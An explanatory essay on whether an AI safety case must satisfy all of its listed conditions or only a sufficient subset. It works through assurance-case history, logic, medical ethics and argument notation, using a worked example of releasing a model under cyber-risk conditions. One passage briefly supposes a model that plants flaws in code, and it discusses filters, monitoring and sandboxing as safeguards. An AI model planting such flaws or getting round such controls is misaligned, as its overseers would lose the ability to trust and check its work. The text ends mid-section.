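# Whether an AI safety case must satisfy every listed condition or only a sufficient subset

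## What a safety case is and why its list of conditions is ambiguous

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that build nuclear plants, railways and aircraft write them, usually before a major decision such as whether to build or open. Since 2024, AI developers and governments have been working out how to write them for the most capable AI models. The top-level claim is the statement that the whole argument has to establish, and the conditions are what the developer undertakes to show in support of that claim. The developer bears the burden of proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a practice in which reviewers presume a system unsafe until someone gives them a convincing argument that it is safe.

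Many safety cases list several conditions but leave unstated whether the developer has to show all of them or only enough of them. The difference matters only when a condition fails, because whether the system may go ahead then depends on which was required.

Safety cases began in British nuclear power. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, traces them to the years after the Windscale reactor accident of 1957, and a law introduced in 1965 made them compulsory. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens recommended that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, with regulators setting goals instead of methods. An accident at the Flixborough chemical plant in 1974, which killed 28 people, and the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, which killed 167, pushed other industries toward the same approach. Early safety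 cases were long narratives, and reviewers often had to work out the argument for themselves. Engineers on a British reactor project in the late 1970s had no good way to fit computer systems into such a narrative, so they began to require an explicit argument from the evidence to the goals. In the 1990s their successors arranged that argument as a hierarchy of claims. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, proposed a version for advanced AI, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) started a research programme on the subject the same year. By September 2026, OpenAI's position in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* was that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), with full safety cases as an aspiration. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in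 *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that the AI versions borrow the name but leave out much of the practice, particularly building the argument from the start of design.

### Claims, evidence and the steps between them

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, use an example from software testing to show the parts of the argument. Engineers want to use the results of random tests to show that a program is reliable. This requires a sound test process, which in turn requires a sound "oracle", the means of judging whether each test came out right. "The oracle is sound" is a claim, meaning a statement about the world that is either true or false. The evidence for it is a record of some observation, in this case that the oracle did well on the previous version of the program. Somebody then has to judge whether this evidence is good enough. One way is to estimate the probability of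 the claim *c* given the evidence *e*, and to accept the claim when P(*c* | *e*) passes some threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the evidence must also help to distinguish the claim from its negation. The evidence may not do so here, because if the requirements have changed since the previous version, good results on the old program don't show how well the oracle handles the new requirements.

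An evidential step goes from evidence to a claim, and a reasoning step, higher in the argument, goes from claims to another claim. In the example, three subclaims support the claim that the test process is sound: the oracle is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the software under test is the actual software. Even if all three are true, the process could still go wrong in another way. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore add a side condition that there are no other threats to the soundness of the process, and this condition needs its own evidence.

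A side condition is logically the same as any other premise. Rushby points out that "assuming *a*, *p* implies *c*" simplifies to "*a* and *p* together imply *c*". So if a side condition is false, the step does not establish its claim, even if the other conditions are true.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

Bloomfield and Rushby at first write only that subclaims "lead to" the claim above them, then distinguish the relations this phrase can cover. In some early safety cases, the link meant only that the authors had divided the case for a claim into smaller cases. On a deductive reading, true subclaims guarantee the claim, while on an inductive reading they strongly suggest it. These relations look the same in a diagram unless the author annotates it. The international standard ISO/IEC 15026 does little to resolve the ambiguity. According to *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based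 Design Principles* (2024), it defines inference as a step that derives a claim from a list of subclaims in a specified context.

Rushby is stricter. In his view the steps of a safety case always have the form

p₁ AND p₂ AND … AND pₙ IMPLIES c

with no "or" anywhere in it. A logician may assert that p₂ or p₃ is true without knowing which. The author of a safety case has to establish each item, so an "or" is out of place. Anyone who reads a bare list as "all of these" can therefore appeal to more than caution, since this is how at least one careful account of the field says that premises combine.

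But a list may contain items that are not premises. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on civil aircraft, lists seven objectives for reviewing a program's high-level requirements but gives no argument for choosing those seven. Rushby takes them to support the claim that the high-level requirements correctly represent the requirements of the wider system. In his first reconstruction, which he later refines, only two of the objectives are premises for this claim: the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, and they are traceable to them. He treats the other five, which include that the requirements are verifiable and that they conform to standards, as confidence claims. A confidence claim increases a reader's confidence in the premises or in the inference from them, but its falsity does not invalidate the conclusion. All seven objectives have the same form, so a reader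 cannot tell from the list alone which are premises.

Lists can also mix conditions from separate arguments. Buhl and colleagues describe the subclaims of an argument as collectively implying the safety objective, so the subclaims are joined by "and". They also let developers choose among several arguments for the same objective: that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm, that control measures prevent it from doing so, that it reliably refrains, or that other AI systems have verified that it will not. These arguments are joined by "or". If a developer puts one condition from the capability argument and two from the control argument in a single list, readers can no longer see which conditions belong together and which are alternatives. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI framework for placing evidence directly under a claim with no argument in between. This is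 a fault of form, and it also leaves readers with no explanation of how the pieces of evidence combine.

### All, any, and the rules in between

A condition is necessary for a claim if the claim cannot be true without it, and sufficient if it is enough on its own to make the claim true. Divisibility by four is sufficient but not necessary for a number to be even, since six is also even. A sufficient set is a group of conditions that together establish the claim. It is minimal if removing any one condition leaves a group that no longer establishes the claim.

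The conjunctive reading of a list requires every condition to hold, while the disjunctive reading requires only one. Both are cases of an "at least *k* of *n*" rule, under which any *k* of the *n* listed conditions are sufficient, with *k* equal to *n* for the conjunctive reading and 1 for the disjunctive. The table applies these rules to three conditions, A, B and C, and adds a rule that depends on which conditions hold, not just how many. "Yes" means the conditions that hold are enough to establish the claim.

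| A | B | C | All three | Any one | At least two | A and (B or C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| true | true | false | no | yes | yes | yes |
| true | false | true | no | yes | yes | yes |
| false | true | true | no | yes | yes | no |
| true | false | false | no | yes | no | no |
| false | true | false | no | yes | no | no |
| false | false | true | no | yes | no | no |
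| false | false | false | no | no | no | no |

"At least two" and "A and (B or C)" give different answers only when B and C hold and A does not. The counting rule lets any condition replace any other. Under "A and (B or C)", nothing can replace A, because it belongs to both minimal sufficient sets, {A, B} and {A, C}. With four conditions, there are many more possibilities than "all" or "any". Excluding the two rules that always give the same answer, there are 166 rules under which establishing another condition never turns a yes into a no.

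A "no" entry means only that this argument has not established safety. Under the formula with the ANDs, the premises are jointly sufficient for the claim but may not be necessary. If a developer cannot establish p₁, the system may still be safe, and another argument may show that it is, just as a number may be even when someone cannot show that it is divisible by four. However, reviewers start by presuming that the system is unsafe, so a failed argument with no replacement is enough to stop a release.

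### A release with four conditions

Suppose that a developer wants to offer a new language model to the public as an online service. The top-level claim of its safety case is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Under the claim stand four conditions:

- C1: tests show that the model gives attackers little help.
- C2: refusals by the model, and filters around it, stop misuse.
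- C3: the developer detects misuse and withdraws access in time.
- C4: the developer protects the model's weights from theft. (The weights are the learned numbers that a thief would need in order to run a copy.)

In the tests for C1, the model completes some of the break-in exercises and fails others, and nobody on the team will sign a statement that it gives attackers little help. The evidence for C2, C3 and C4 is good. Is release justified?

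The team here cannot show that C1 is true, though C1 has not turned out to be false. Anthropic planned for this situation in its 2024 sketches of safety cases, which assume that developers cannot rule out that their model could cause a catastrophe, although it may be unable to.

A reviewer who wants to refuse the release can argue that the developer listed four conditions with no "or" between them, and presumably would have left out C1 and skipped its tests if it thought the other three were enough. A reviewer who wants to allow the release can answer that C2 and C3 look like precautions against a model that would help attackers, and that there is little point in filtering the output of a model that could not help them.

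Layers of protection can back one another up without any one of them being sufficient alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says, "If one layer fails, others help prevent harm", which at first seems to favour the permissive reviewer. But at each stage OpenAI tests whether the *combined* protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. The company also says that a July 2026 incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face showed why it should not rely on sandboxing (confining a model to a sealed-off computing environment) alone.

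Both reviewers also need a side condition that the developer has not written down, which is that no serious cyber risk from the release falls outside the four conditions. The answer for C1 depends on which route to harm each condition is meant to block, which cannot be determined from the list.

### Three questions in one

Imagine the meeting about C1. An engineer thinks it can go, because in her view C2, C3 and C4 still imply the claim. A compliance officer thinks it cannot, because company policy names capability tests as a requirement. A statistician has no quarrel with either of them and wants to know how much less sure everyone ought to be. They have all heard "must all four hold?" and are answering different questions:

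1. Does the claim still follow without C1?
2. Does the acceptance rule permit a yes without C1? (An acceptance rule is the rule a decision-maker uses to turn the state of the conditions into a yes or a no.)
3. How much confidence does the case lose without C1?

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, treat the decision and the safety justification as two separate things that the decision-maker has to understand. Within the justification, they list logical validity separately from sufficient confidence in the top-level claim.

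Whether the claim follows depends only on the argument, not on company policy. If the remaining conditions and side conditions could all be true while the release still posed an unacceptable cyber risk, the deductive argument needs C1 or a substitute.

Acceptance rules also depend on other considerations, such as how much harm a failure would do. Rushby reports that under DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, developers of the most critical aircraft software had to meet all 66 objectives. For the next levels down, the number was 65, then 57, then 28. An objective dropped at a lower level still has the same logical bearing on whether the software is correct, but the guidelines require less assurance because a failure would matter less. At the top level, DO-178C requires developers to meet all seven objectives for high-level requirements, including the five that the inference in the first reconstruction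 does not rely on. So a rule can require a condition that the argument does not need. A rule can also omit a condition that the argument does need. For example, a developer that adopted the rule "any three of the four" could be permitted to release a model with a route to harm still open.

Confidence is the probability an assessor gives to a claim's being true. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems* ties confidence in a conclusion to the validity of the inference and confidence in its premises, and losing C1 might weaken either. Suppose the engineer is right that the claim follows from C2, C3 and C4. An assessor may still have been counting on C1 in case the filters turned out worse than they looked, and she may now lower her confidence from 0.99 to 0.95. Her doubt (one minus her confidence) would then rise fivefold, from 0.01 to 0.05, and this increase would matter to a regulator who cares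 about the chance of a serious attack.

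## Separating conditions that are evidence from conditions that are duties

In the meeting about C1, the engineer and the compliance officer could both be right, because the engineer was judging the argument and the compliance officer was applying company policy. An evidential condition matters because its truth makes the claim more likely or helps to prove it. A duty is a moral, legal or contractual condition that somebody owes whether or not it supports the claim. The test is whether the developer would still owe the condition if someone had established the claim beyond doubt by other means. If so, the condition is a duty, and strong evidence elsewhere cannot make up for its absence.

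Suppose the developer's list had a fifth condition, C5, requiring it to tell users about the monitoring of their conversations that it does under C3 to detect misuse. If everyone knew that the release posed no unacceptable cyber risk, nobody would need the filter tests behind C2 as evidence. But the developer would still owe users notice for as long as it monitored their conversations. More filter tests would not meet that obligation, because users still would not know about the monitoring.

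The test works only on a claim about the facts. If the claim is "this release is ethical", establishing it already requires showing that the developer met its duties, so the test gives no information. "Acceptably safe" can cause the same problem when "acceptably" covers fair treatment of the people at risk. Whoever writes the safety case can avoid this by making one claim about how large the risk is and another about whether the developer may impose it.

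Some conditions are both evidence and duties. C4, the protection of the weights, supports the safety claim, and the developer may also have promised it in a contract with a business partner. If engineers showed that a thief could do no harm with the weights, the developer could drop C4 from the safety argument, but the contract would still require it to protect the weights.

### Two lists from medicine

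Emanuel, Wendler and Grady (2000), in *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?*, give seven requirements for research on human subjects:

- The study has social or scientific value.
- Its methods are valid.
- The investigators select subjects fairly.
- The balance of risks and benefits is favourable.
- People with no connection to the study review it.
- Subjects give informed consent.
- The investigators respect subjects throughout, for example by protecting their privacy and letting them withdraw.

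A study has to meet all seven requirements, but for different reasons. Fair selection is a matter of justice, since investigators have recruited people for risky studies because they were convenient or could not easily protect themselves. Consent is a matter of respect for people's own decisions. Validity is purely evidential for the claim that a drug works, but Emanuel and colleagues also regard a badly designed study as a wrong to its subjects, who run a risk for nothing.

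Even if an investigator knew for certain that her trial would harm nobody and would produce useful knowledge, she would still have to get the subjects' consent, choose them fairly and keep their records private. She would no longer need independent review to keep her own interests from distorting the study, but she would still need it to make her accountable to the public.

Emanuel and colleagues also say that investigators may not count payment, or unrelated medical services such as a hepatitis vaccine, among the benefits they weigh against a subject's risks. Otherwise, investigators could meet the risk-benefit requirement for even the riskiest study by paying subjects more.

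The paper is less strict about consent than its list suggests. Its abstract calls informed consent neither necessary nor sufficient, then calls all seven requirements necessary. The explanation is that consent and independent review are procedures, and other procedures may serve the same values. For instance, a patient may have left an advance directive about research. In an emergency, strict guidelines allow doctors to enrol an unconscious patient whose family they cannot reach. The most important guideline is that experts have no consensus on which treatment is better, so that the patient is no worse off for taking part. Strong evidence for the new treatment would remove the grounds for this exception, because it would produce a consensus.

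In *The Environment and Disease*, the medical statistician Hill (1965) asked when an observed association, such as that between a dust and a lung disease, justifies concluding that one causes the other. He offered nine viewpoints: the strength of the association, its consistency across studies, its specificity to one disease or group, temporality (whether the exposure came first), a biological gradient (more disease with more exposure), biological plausibility, coherence with known facts, experiment, and analogy with known causes. He did not require any of them as an indispensable condition.

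For several of the nine items, Hill described a case in which the item was missing and the conclusion was still sound. Milk transmitted scarlet fever, diphtheria and typhoid, so anyone who insisted on specificity would have wrongly cleared it as a cause. Arsenic causes skin cancer in people, although nobody had produced cancer with it in an animal. At a nickel refinery in South Wales, sixteen men out of about a thousand died of lung cancer in ten years, when about one death was expected from the death rates at the time. Eleven more died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when less than one death was expected. Hill knew of no parallel investigation that could show consistency, and investigators had not identified the causal agent, but he had no difficulty calling the refinery a grave hazard.

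Hill also showed that the strength of an association can make up for its lack of specificity. Critics of the research on smoking objected that smokers died more often from many causes, not only lung cancer. Hill replied that even if deaths from other causes rose by 10, 20 or 50 percent in smokers, deaths from lung cancer rose by 900 to 1,000 percent. One viewpoint can make up for another because all nine help answer the same question, whether some other explanation is at least as likely as cause and effect. The requirements in the ethical list protect different things, so greater scientific validity cannot make up for failing to ask subjects for their consent.

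A list of evidence looks like a list of duties, and readers have mistaken one for the other. According to *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, Hill's lecture became famous as a checklist, which he never meant it to be.

*Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity* says that Hill made an exception for temporality, but his lecture does not contain one. The exception is still reasonable, because a cause cannot come after its effect. If someone proves that the disease came before its supposed cause, the hypothesis fails however strong the association is. So an evidential condition can be indispensable without being a duty. The duty test identifies the duties on a list, but it does not show that the remaining conditions can replace one another.

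### A disputed list: just war

Another list of moral conditions comes from just war theory, the branch of ethics about when a state may go to war and how it may fight. Its usual conditions for starting a war are a just cause, a legitimate authority, a right intention, last resort, a reasonable chance of success, and harm in proportion to the good at stake. Writers in the tradition usually require all of them, so even a state with an excellent cause must not go to war if it could get what it is entitled to through negotiation.

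Philosophers disagree about which conditions a war must meet to be just. Some would drop right intention, because a government that stops a massacre for selfish reasons has still stopped it. Some would drop legitimate authority, because an oppressed population may have no authority to speak for it. Others doubt that people facing annihilation need a reasonable chance of success before they resist. Others treat that condition as part of proportionality, since a hopeless war does harm for no gain.

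These are arguments that a supposed duty does not exist, has exceptions, or repeats another item. They would shorten or qualify the list, but every remaining item would still have to hold. For example, someone can reject the requirement of right intention without thinking that a very just cause excuses disproportionate harm.

### Lists that mix the two

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) deliberately put safety and other ethical concerns into one structure (BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded"). They begin with four principles from medical ethics: do good, do no harm, respect human autonomy and be just. The argument that a particular system is safe supports a wider ethical argument, whose top claim is that benefits, tolerable remaining risks and tolerable limits on autonomy are distributed equitably among everyone affected.

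One example from Habli and colleagues is a robot that helps people with limited mobility to dress at home. It monitors the user, controls the heating, lights and curtains, and can put her in touch with a support team. Even if engineers proved that the robot could never injure anyone, the developer would still have a duty to give the user privacy while she undresses and some control over what the robot does. Her autonomy is also evidence of safety if the safety case relies on human oversight to control a risk. Habli and colleagues point out that people who cannot act freely are less effective as a check on an AI system, so a loss of autonomy would weaken the safety claim.

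Habli and colleagues expect trade-offs between principles, for example between transparency and privacy. These trade-offs are consistent with the rule that strength elsewhere cannot make up for a missing duty, because that rule is about strength of evidence. A user may reasonably accept some intrusion for the benefit of living independently, and the developer has to justify that exchange to the people affected or their representatives. A more precise estimate of the robot's accident rate gives the user no such benefit. Habli and colleagues also rule out some exchanges, such as a deployment in which one group bears risk and gets no benefit.

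DO-178C, the aircraft software guidelines, mixes evidence and duties less obviously. Rushby reports that developers of the most critical software must meet 71 objectives. These include confidence claims, such as the claim that the high-level requirements are verifiable. If a developer had proved by other means that those requirements matched what the wider system needs, their verifiability would add nothing to the case for correctness. But the developer would still have to meet the objective or show that an alternative method achieves it.

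By the duty test, the developer has a duty to meet the objective, but only because the guidelines require it, and they require it for the sake of evidence. An authority can therefore accept a substitute that serves the same purpose. DO-178C allows alternative methods if the developer explains why they will satisfy the objectives, though this is hard to do because, as Rushby notes, the guidelines give no explicit rationale for their own methods. An ethics committee, by contrast, cannot waive consent on the grounds that a trial's evidence is good, because the investigators owe it to the subject to obtain consent.

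When a condition is a duty, it helps to ask who could release the developer from it, and on what grounds. The compliance officer's objection to dropping C1 rests on company policy. The company wrote that policy and can amend it, unless it has also promised outsiders to follow its published criteria. But the company has no authority to cancel the duty to tell users about monitoring.

### Why a regulator may demand every item

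Predictability is one good reason for a regulator to insist on all 71 objectives, even if some of them only add confidence. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, uses the term "procedural objectivity" for a process that gives the same outcome whoever carries it out, such as marking a multiple-choice exam. With a fixed list, a developer knows before it starts what it will have to show, and two reviewers who disagree about how much verifiable requirements matter will still make the same decision.

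A fixed list also makes selective reporting harder. Suppose an unsafe program has a 20% chance of passing each of four independent reviews by luck. If the regulator names one review in advance, the program has a 20% chance of getting through. If the developer can run all four and submit only the best result, the program is stopped only if it fails every review, so its chance of getting through rises to 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. If it must pass all four, its chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. But requiring all four also rejects more good programs. A sound program with a 95% chance of passing each review has only about an 81% chance of passing all four.

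Reviewers can be selective as well. Rushby regards confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what supports one's existing view, as one of the main difficulties in judging assurance cases. A reviewer who is free to decide which conditions matter can excuse a favoured system from the ones it fails.

These are reasons for a rule of practice. A regulator that refuses a program for missing one objective is applying a rule that it expects to work well over many decisions. It has not shown that the program is faulty, or even that meeting the other 70 objectives leaves the program's correctness in doubt.

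How well the rule works depends partly on experience. Rushby wrote in 2015 that nobody had traced a serious airplane incident to faulty software, although investigators had traced some to faulty software requirements. He added that this record becomes harder to rely on as systems and methods change. Habli and colleagues report similar thinking behind Britain's move from compliance rules to goals, since prescriptive standards can lag behind a fast-changing industry. A regulator who wrote 71 mandatory objectives for AI models would gain predictability, but would have no comparable record to show that they were the right objectives.

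A regulator can require the developer to examine and report every item without requiring a favourable result on each. This weaker rule keeps much of the protection against selective reporting. Hill recommended a similar approach to causation, in which researchers study an association from all nine viewpoints before reaching a verdict, but no single viewpoint has to support causation. Under such a rule, the developer in the C1 case would have to run the capability tests and submit the mixed results, and the reviewers would then judge how those results affected the safety case.

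### The moral cost of being wrong

Some philosophers of science think that evidence and morality are harder to separate than this because of inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, points out that no scientific hypothesis is ever completely verified. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. She should be very confident before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, but she can accept with less confidence that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

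One reply is that scientists should report a probability and let others decide what to do with it. Rudner answers that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is the right one, so she has already judged the evidence sufficient. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics of Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. *Inductive Risk* argues instead that scientists who let values guide how they handle the risk of error would probably weaken the justification for their conclusions.

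Hill thought that, on scientific grounds, a judgement of the evidence should not depend on its consequences, but that the strength of evidence needed for action should. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence, since little harm would follow if the suspicion were wrong, but he would want very strong evidence before making people stop smoking.

The threshold for accepting a claim in a safety case depends partly on how morally serious an error would be. In the C1 example, the assessor's confidence in the claim was 0.99 with C1 and 0.95 without it. If the regulator accepts 0.95, the release can go ahead without C1. If an attack would be so damaging that the regulator requires 0.98 (a figure it might calculate from how bad each of the two possible errors would be), the developer needs C1. C2, C3 and C4 imply the same thing in both cases, so whether all four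 conditions must hold can change with the stakes even if the argument stays the same.

C1 does not become a duty when this happens. If someone established beyond doubt that the release posed no unacceptable risk, the regulator would have no chance of error left to worry about, and so no reason to want C1.

Douglas goes further. She thinks that moral judgements enter long before anyone accepts a conclusion. Her main example is a 1978 study in which researchers gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three groups re-examined the slides and came to different conclusions about the cancer rates. Marking doubtful slides as clean risks making dioxin look safer than it is, while marking them as cancerous risks burdensome and unnecessary regulation. Those testing the model for C1 face a similar choice when it completes a break-in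 exercise only after a hint. Whether they record a success affects the evidence for C1, but not what C1 would support if it were true.

Background assumptions are more difficult, because they are part of the reasoning. For example, toxicologists disagree about whether certain carcinogens have a threshold dose, below which they do no harm. An argument that a dose is safe because it is below the threshold fails if no threshold exists. Douglas argues that scientists who choose between such assumptions should consider which errors would be worse. If she is right, moral considerations influence which steps a safety case may contain. Even so, the assumption is a side condition, and the moral judgement is about how much evidence to demand before accepting it. What follows with or without the assumption is still a matter of logic. A safety case therefore has thresholds for evidence throughout, and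 raising any of them can make another condition necessary.

Douglas limits values to this role, writing that they "cannot act in place of evidence". A developer who believes that its model will do great good can argue that reviewers should accept less confidence in its safety, but that good is not a reason to believe that the filters work.

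## Finding what each condition does in the argument

A developer that has separated its duties from its evidence still has to work out how the evidential conditions support the claim. Two conditions may be what logicians call "linked", meaning that neither supports the claim without the other, or "convergent", meaning that each gives some support on its own.

### Linked and convergent reasons

The philosopher Monroe Beardsley wrote of reasons converging on a conclusion in a 1950 textbook, and Stephen Thomas added the term "linked" in a 1977 textbook. Hitchcock (2014), in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, illustrates linked reasons with the argument that Mars has no life because its atmosphere is in a stable equilibrium, which it would not be if anything lived there. Neither the observation about the atmosphere nor the general statement about how life would affect it supports the conclusion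 alone.

His example of a convergent argument is a case against capital punishment. The premises are that the death penalty violates human rights codes, that nobody can reverse it after a wrongful conviction, that it deters no better than a long prison term, and that there are other ways to stop a convict from repeating the crime. Someone who rejects the premise about deterrence can still weigh the other three.

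A case for C1, the condition that the model gives attackers little help, could contain both linked and convergent premises. "The model failed every exercise" and "any model that could seriously help attackers would have passed at least one" are linked. If an outside laboratory also tested the model, its results and the developer's would converge, since each would give C1 some support even without the other.

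Convergent reasons are not always interchangeable. Each of Thomas Aquinas's five proofs that God exists is a complete argument, so a reader can judge it without the other four. The four points about capital punishment belong to a single argument, and a reader might want all four before agreeing with it. A developer who shows that its conditions converge has therefore shown only that a reviewer can remove a failed condition and judge what remains, not that any one condition is enough.

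### Removing a condition or supposing it false

Logicians have tried to tell linked reasons from convergent ones by changing one premise and seeing how that affects the support for the conclusion. Hitchcock lists several of these tests and regards the whole effort as futile.

Some tests suppose that a premise is false. On Thomas's version, premises are linked if the conclusion then has less support. This test would wrongly count the premises of the case against capital punishment as linked, because that case gets weaker if the death penalty turns out to be a good deterrent. The logician Irving Copi set a stricter test, on which premises are linked only if no support remains. Hitchcock's counterexample adds a false third premise to the Mars argument, that Mars is an asteroid. The other two premises still prove the conclusion, so Copi's test would no longer count the argument as linked, even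 though those two premises still depend on each other.

Other tests remove the premise instead. The argumentation scholar Snoeck Henkemans asks whether the remaining premises are still sufficient. If two laboratories test a model separately and reviewers want clean results from both, removing either result leaves too little support for the claim. The results therefore count as linked under this test, even though each supports the claim separately. Vorobej asks whether removing the premise reduces the argument to a weaker type, for example from one that proves its conclusion to one that only makes it likely. Removing the asteroid premise doesn't weaken the argument in this way, so idle premises cause the same problem for this test as for Copi's.

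The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) explains that, in standard logic, a conclusion that follows deductively from A and B also follows from A, B and any further premise D. So the fact that a valid safety argument includes a condition doesn't show that the argument uses it.

Removing a premise can also have a different effect from doubting it. Hitchcock's example is an argument that doctors should not deceive patients about their condition, because everyone would agree on reflection that publicly allowing such deception would have worse consequences than publicly forbidding it. The argument also has a general premise, that breaking the moral rule against deception is unjustified in such circumstances. A reader might reasonably find the argument moderately strong without the general premise, but Hitchcock thinks it is weak at best if that premise is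 included and in doubt.

The same thing can happen with C1. If the developer deletes it from the list, reviewers see three well-supported conditions and nothing about the model's abilities. But the team's mixed test results are still relevant to whether the filters are good enough, so the developer has to keep those results in the safety case even if it no longer relies on C1.

Hitchcock concludes that "linked" and "convergent" primarily describe ways in which premises support a conclusion, and only secondarily describe arguments. Readers can divide the premises of a text in more or less reasonable ways, and there may be no fact about which way is right. He also points out that the tests are circular in practice, because people classify an argument to find out how to evaluate it but have to evaluate it to apply the tests.

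This is less of a problem for safety cases. A reviewer can delete a condition and check whether the claim still follows without deciding whether the premises are "linked". If the text is ambiguous, the reviewer can also ask the developer which relation they meant.

### Four types of argument

Cyra and Górski (2011), in *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment*, ask developers to state this relation for every step of a "trust case", which extends a safety case to properties such as privacy and security. They distinguish four types of argument by what happens when a condition is false.

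In a *necessary and sufficient condition list*, the claim is true if all the conditions are true and false if any of them is false. Cyra and Górski give the example of health data from medical devices, which is reliable if the devices and the channels that transmit the data are both reliable. An AI example is the claim that every answer reaching a user has been filtered. The conditions are that answers sent through the website are filtered and that answers sent through the programming interface are too. If the programming interface bypasses the filter, the claim is false.

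A *sufficient condition list* also establishes the claim when all its conditions are true, but if one is false, the claim may be true or false. A device may give valid data because it conforms to the European directive on medical devices, but a device that does not conform may give valid data too. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) discusses an AI example from Barrett and colleagues that fits this type. The claim is that a developer will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The conditions are that the developer detects any new kind of cyber attack within one day, updates the safety case within five more, and takes the system offline within one day after that. If detection takes two days, the developer can still meet the deadline by updating the safety case in three days.

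In a *complementary* argument, each condition covers part of the claim. Cyra and Górski imagine an eye specialist, a throat specialist and a dentist who each report that a person is healthy. If the dentist withdraws her report, the other two still support the conclusion but cover less of it. Similarly, a developer might use separate tests on phishing, malware and network intrusion to support the claim that its model generally refuses to write attack code. If the intrusion tests turn out to be worthless, the other two sets of tests still support the claim.

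In an *alternative* argument, two or more independent lines of support each back the whole claim. A person's fitness and lack of symptoms are one reason to think she is healthy, and a comprehensive medical examination that finds no problems is another. To support the claim that its model does not plant flaws in the code it writes, a developer might review a large sample of that code and separately study the model's internal workings. If the study's method proves unreliable, the code review still supports the claim.

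Some conditions partly overlap, as a general medical examination and laboratory tests do. Cyra and Górski treat such conditions as complementary if the overlap is small and as alternatives if it is large.

Which type applies often depends on how the developer words the claim. If the claim were that the model *always* refuses to write attack code, a single failure in the intrusion tests would make it false, and the same three conditions would all be necessary. Differences in wording may explain an inconsistency between two papers from the same group. *Representing and appraising Toulmin model arguments in trust cases* (Górski, Cyra and colleagues, 2008) treats decomposition into simpler properties as complementary, with the validity of information from medical devices as its example. The 2011 paper uses a very similar argument about devices as its example of a necessary and sufficient list.

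The names are not standard either. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, call subclaims "complementary" when they must all hold, though they also let some subclaims matter less than others. Their example is an argument that a system is safe because engineers have dealt with every hazard. Górski and colleagues classify such risk arguments as necessary and sufficient lists. So a reviewer who reads that an argument is complementary still has to ask what happens when one condition fails.

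Cyra and Górski tested three of the four types on master's students, leaving out the sufficient condition list because it resembles the necessary and sufficient one. Each student judged the conclusions of simple arguments of a single type, given different ratings of the conditions. The researchers then adjusted their rules for combining ratings to fit the answers from 24 of the 31 students' questionnaires. The adjusted rules differed from the students' answers by about one step on a six-level confidence scale, roughly as much as students differed from their own earlier answers when they saw a question again. This is limited support for the method because the researchers measured the rules' accuracy on the same answers they had used to fit them. The students also did not have to identify an argument's type, which a reviewer with an unlabelled list must do.

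### What the diagrams show

Most safety cases use a diagram to show how claims and evidence fit together. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), "goals" are claims, "solutions" refer to evidence, "contexts" give background, and "strategies" describe how lower goals support a higher one. A developer can write "argument by two independent methods" or "argument over all hazards" in a strategy box. The same plain arrows run to the goals below in both cases, so the arrows don't show whether those goals are alternative or complementary. Guiochet and colleagues treat strategies as purely descriptive and leave them out of their calculations, and they have to decide this separately for each group of goals.

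GSN's symbol for choice, a solid diamond, belongs to its notation for patterns, which are reusable templates for arguments. A label beside the diamond gives the number of options to select, for example one of three. The developer who fills in the template makes the selection, and the finished safety case contains only the selected options. The diamond therefore does not allow a reviewer to disregard a line of support that the developer included.

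Claims-Arguments-Evidence, the other common notation, gives the argument its own place between a claim and its support. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define an argument as a rule that links subclaims and evidence to the claim. They sort arguments for AI systems into demonstrative, comparative, causal, risk-based and normative types. These labels describe the kind of reasoning but don't show whether every subclaim is needed. A comparative argument, for instance that a new model is no riskier than the last, could need all of its subclaims or only some. To make clear which are needed, the developer has to write out the rule, such as "the claim holds if either of these subclaims holds".

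Trust cases make the structure easier to see by giving each independent argument for a claim its own strategy and its own "warrant", a statement of why the premises support the conclusion. Górski and colleagues require these warrants to be independent of each other.

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, gives side conditions a separate place in the diagram but always joins subclaims by "and". A developer who means "or" can still put it inside a single claim. For example, one subclaim could be that either the filters or the monitoring will stop a given kind of misuse. The developer would then have to show that at least one of them will.

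### Whether every line of support must hold

Bloomfield and Rushby explain their use of "and" with an example from aircraft software. Engineers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code, such as disabled debugging routines, because a fault might cause that code to run. Their tests do not quite reach the coverage they wanted, so they add static analysis, which examines the code without running it. Suppose the analysis tool turns out to be faulty. Can the engineers rely on the tests alone?

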